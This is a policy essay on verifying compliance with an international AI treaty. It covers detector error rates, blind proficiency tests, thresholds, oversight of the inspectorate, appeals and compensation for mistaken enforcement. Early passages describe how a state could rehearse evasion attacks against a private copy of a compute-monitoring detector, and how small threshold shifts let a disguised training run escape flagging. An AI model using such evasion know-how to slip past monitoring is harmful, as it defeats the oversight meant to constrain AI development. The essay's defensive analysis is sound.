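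A system's average detection rate in a red-team exercise can be misleading. If attackers try 20 methods and the system catches 19, its detection rate is 95%. But a state could build a copy of the system, try all 20 methods in private and use only the one that works. Cankaya warns of such rehearsals in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, and proposes several layers of checks, because the attacker would have to beat all of them at once, every time. Even so, auditors should report how well the system did against the best attack, as well as its average detection rate.

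Laboratories that interpret the evidence need tests too. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends samples with known contents to several laboratories and compares their answers. The World Anti-Doping Agency tests laboratories this way, and disguises some of the samples as ordinary ones from athletes. For an AI treaty, the organiser could send identical recordings of chips to American and Chinese analysts. The set should include many violations, because two laboratories that cleared everything would agree perfectly if all the recordings were innocent.

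### When a test result expires

A detector that passes its tests may fail them after a software update or a change of chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, recommends giving each finding a "validity period" and revisiting it when the system changes. A verifier could do the same for error rates. A new chip, sensor or type of declared work would end the period early.

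Small changes might be enough to make a detector miss part of a violation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, any window scoring above 0.629 was flagged, and the lowest score from the best-disguised training run was 0.658. When the experimenter recalculated the threshold from random resamples of the same recordings, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. A slightly higher threshold, at 0.658 or above, would have left part of the hidden run unflagged.

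Strict error targets make frequent retesting difficult. It takes about 30,000 site-months without a false flag to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 innocent sites would be flagged in a month. With 10,000 sites, that takes three months. If the operators updated their software every quarter, the result would be out of date as soon as the test finished. Auditors could save time by running old recordings through new versions of the detector's software, but old recordings would not show how new chips behave.

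The verifier also has to decide in advance when to suspend a failing detector. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of violations. It could require the detector to catch all 59 planted violations, but a detector that catches 99% of violations would fail that test 45% of the time. If auditors planted 181 violations and allowed up to four misses, the same detector would fail only about 4% of the time, and a bad detector would be no more likely to pass.

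MIRI's draft is stricter. If the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate, decides that its methods can't provide "sufficient assurance", operators must switch off the affected chips until those methods can. This guards against missed violations, but innocent operators lose money when the verifier's equipment fails. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, two weeks without a working detector would cost a site with 100,000 chips about $67 million. The rule makes less sense when the problem is that a detector raises too many false flags. The verifier could then let the chips keep running, send inspectors and stop using the detector's flags as grounds for coercive action.

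### Who checks the verifier?

In MIRI's draft, the Coalition Technical Body would choose the detection methods, judge whether they were good enough and lead research to improve them, so it would have reasons to overlook its own mistakes. The main safeguard is that the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the inspectorate would have to give both everything it received or generated. American analysts who thought a Chinese site had been wrongly cleared could examine the same data.

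Other countries would not have the same right to the data, and the two powers are also the most likely accusers and suspects. The articles on monitoring, inspections, disputes and the use of force set no maximum error rates and do not require anyone outside the system to test the detectors. A conference of all members would review the agreement every three years and could ask for such tests, but the draft does not require it to.

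Other proposals have concentrated on finding violations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. None of the categories in their comparison covers testing the detectors. But they deliberately left out dispute resolution and penalties, so some of the proposals may address error more than the comparison shows.

Friedman's related objection to Plan A, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that even with good sensors, the two countries would still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Published error rates would not create that trust on their own, but they would give the countries something more specific to argue about. An audit office with American, Chinese and neutral staff could run the blind tests, provided no single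 country could change the test plan or suppress the results.

### What may the accused see?

An operator can't challenge a flag without knowing what caused it. But if the verifier explains exactly how its detector works, future violators will know what to avoid. Some detectors have performed badly against operators who knew their design.

MIRI's draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an explanation. If that fails, the Executive Council provides "appropriate information" about the case. The draft doesn't specify whether the accused may examine the detector's readings or have its own experts test them. The United States and China would have the inspectorate's data anyway, but a smaller country might have to answer an accusation without seeing most of the evidence.

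Secret intelligence is also hard to audit, because agencies often share it on the condition that nobody passes it on without the original agency's permission. The draft's commentary notes that this can exclude even oversight bodies, and suggests adapting such practices to protect secrets gathered while enforcing the ban on AI research. An auditor might then be unable to discover that two damning reports came from the same informant. American analysts overrated their evidence about Iraq because they didn't realize that reports shared a source.

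Cankaya's proposed system would give an honest operator a better chance to defend itself. Devices on a data centre's network would record what its chips did and send the verifier a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. The operator would keep the records. The verifier could later demand a random selection of them, and a sealed computer would check these and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. If the operator thought the checking software was wrong, an appeal panel could run corrected software on the same records, using the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them. The system is still only a design, and it relies on guards and inspections to stop anyone from tampering with the devices.

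It would also have to distinguish cheating from malfunction. A mismatched record could come from an evasion attempt, a cosmic ray that altered one bit, or a bug in the verifier's software. Cankaya warns that cheats will blame malfunctions if these are common, while a verifier that treats every bug as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes identifying the typical causes of false positives before the system goes into use, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a verdict of error or malice, but leaves open what procedure both sides would accept.

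### Appeals and compensation

Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but the share that succeed is a poor measure of how often the verifier is wrong. Suppose it penalises 100 operators, 20 appeal and 15 win. The verifier could cite an error rate of 15% of all penalties, while its critics could cite 75% of appeals. Since nobody has re-examined the other 80 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Some innocent operators would accept a penalty rather than expose their secrets, so a panel should also review a random sample of the cases where nobody appealed.

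The drafts offer little to an operator that wants to appeal. *Article IV*, from If Anyone Builds It, lets the inspectorate halt a training run that shows worrying capabilities until it considers the run safe. The article allows appeals against excessive delay in approving a run but provides none against the halt itself. The inspectorate must give every member enough information to judge for itself whether a declared run broke the treaty, but only after concluding that it did.

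MIRI's later draft requires "credible evidence" of a violation before a country uses force, but sets no minimum probability that the violation occurred. A country that sabotages or bombs a data centre must publish its reasons, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If the Council finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can reprimand the attacker, call for sanctions or order it to give up chips. The United States and China would be the Council's first members. If the finding required consensus, as a challenge inspection does, either could block a ruling against itself. The earlier version, *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, also required the Council to report its review to a conference of all the treaty's members, but the later draft doesn't.

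Neither version of the article on the use of force provides for compensation after a mistaken attack. Under both, members also must not retaliate against "measured" actions taken under the treaty, so an innocent country would be expected to accept the damage and complain to the Council.

Compensation would repair the damage and also give operators more reason to comply. In the earlier example of mistaken punishment, an operator lost 3 on average by complying and only 2 by violating. If a tribunal cleared the innocent operators and repaid 80% of their losses, an operator who complied would lose only 0.6 on average. The effect would be smaller if the tribunal also cleared some violators by mistake.

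If the inspectorate made the payments from its own budget, it would have a reason to avoid false accusations, but it might also ignore real violations to save money. A fund that all the members paid into would avoid that problem for routine halts. For an attack, it would be better to charge the country that ordered it, since that country had the final chance to wait for better evidence.
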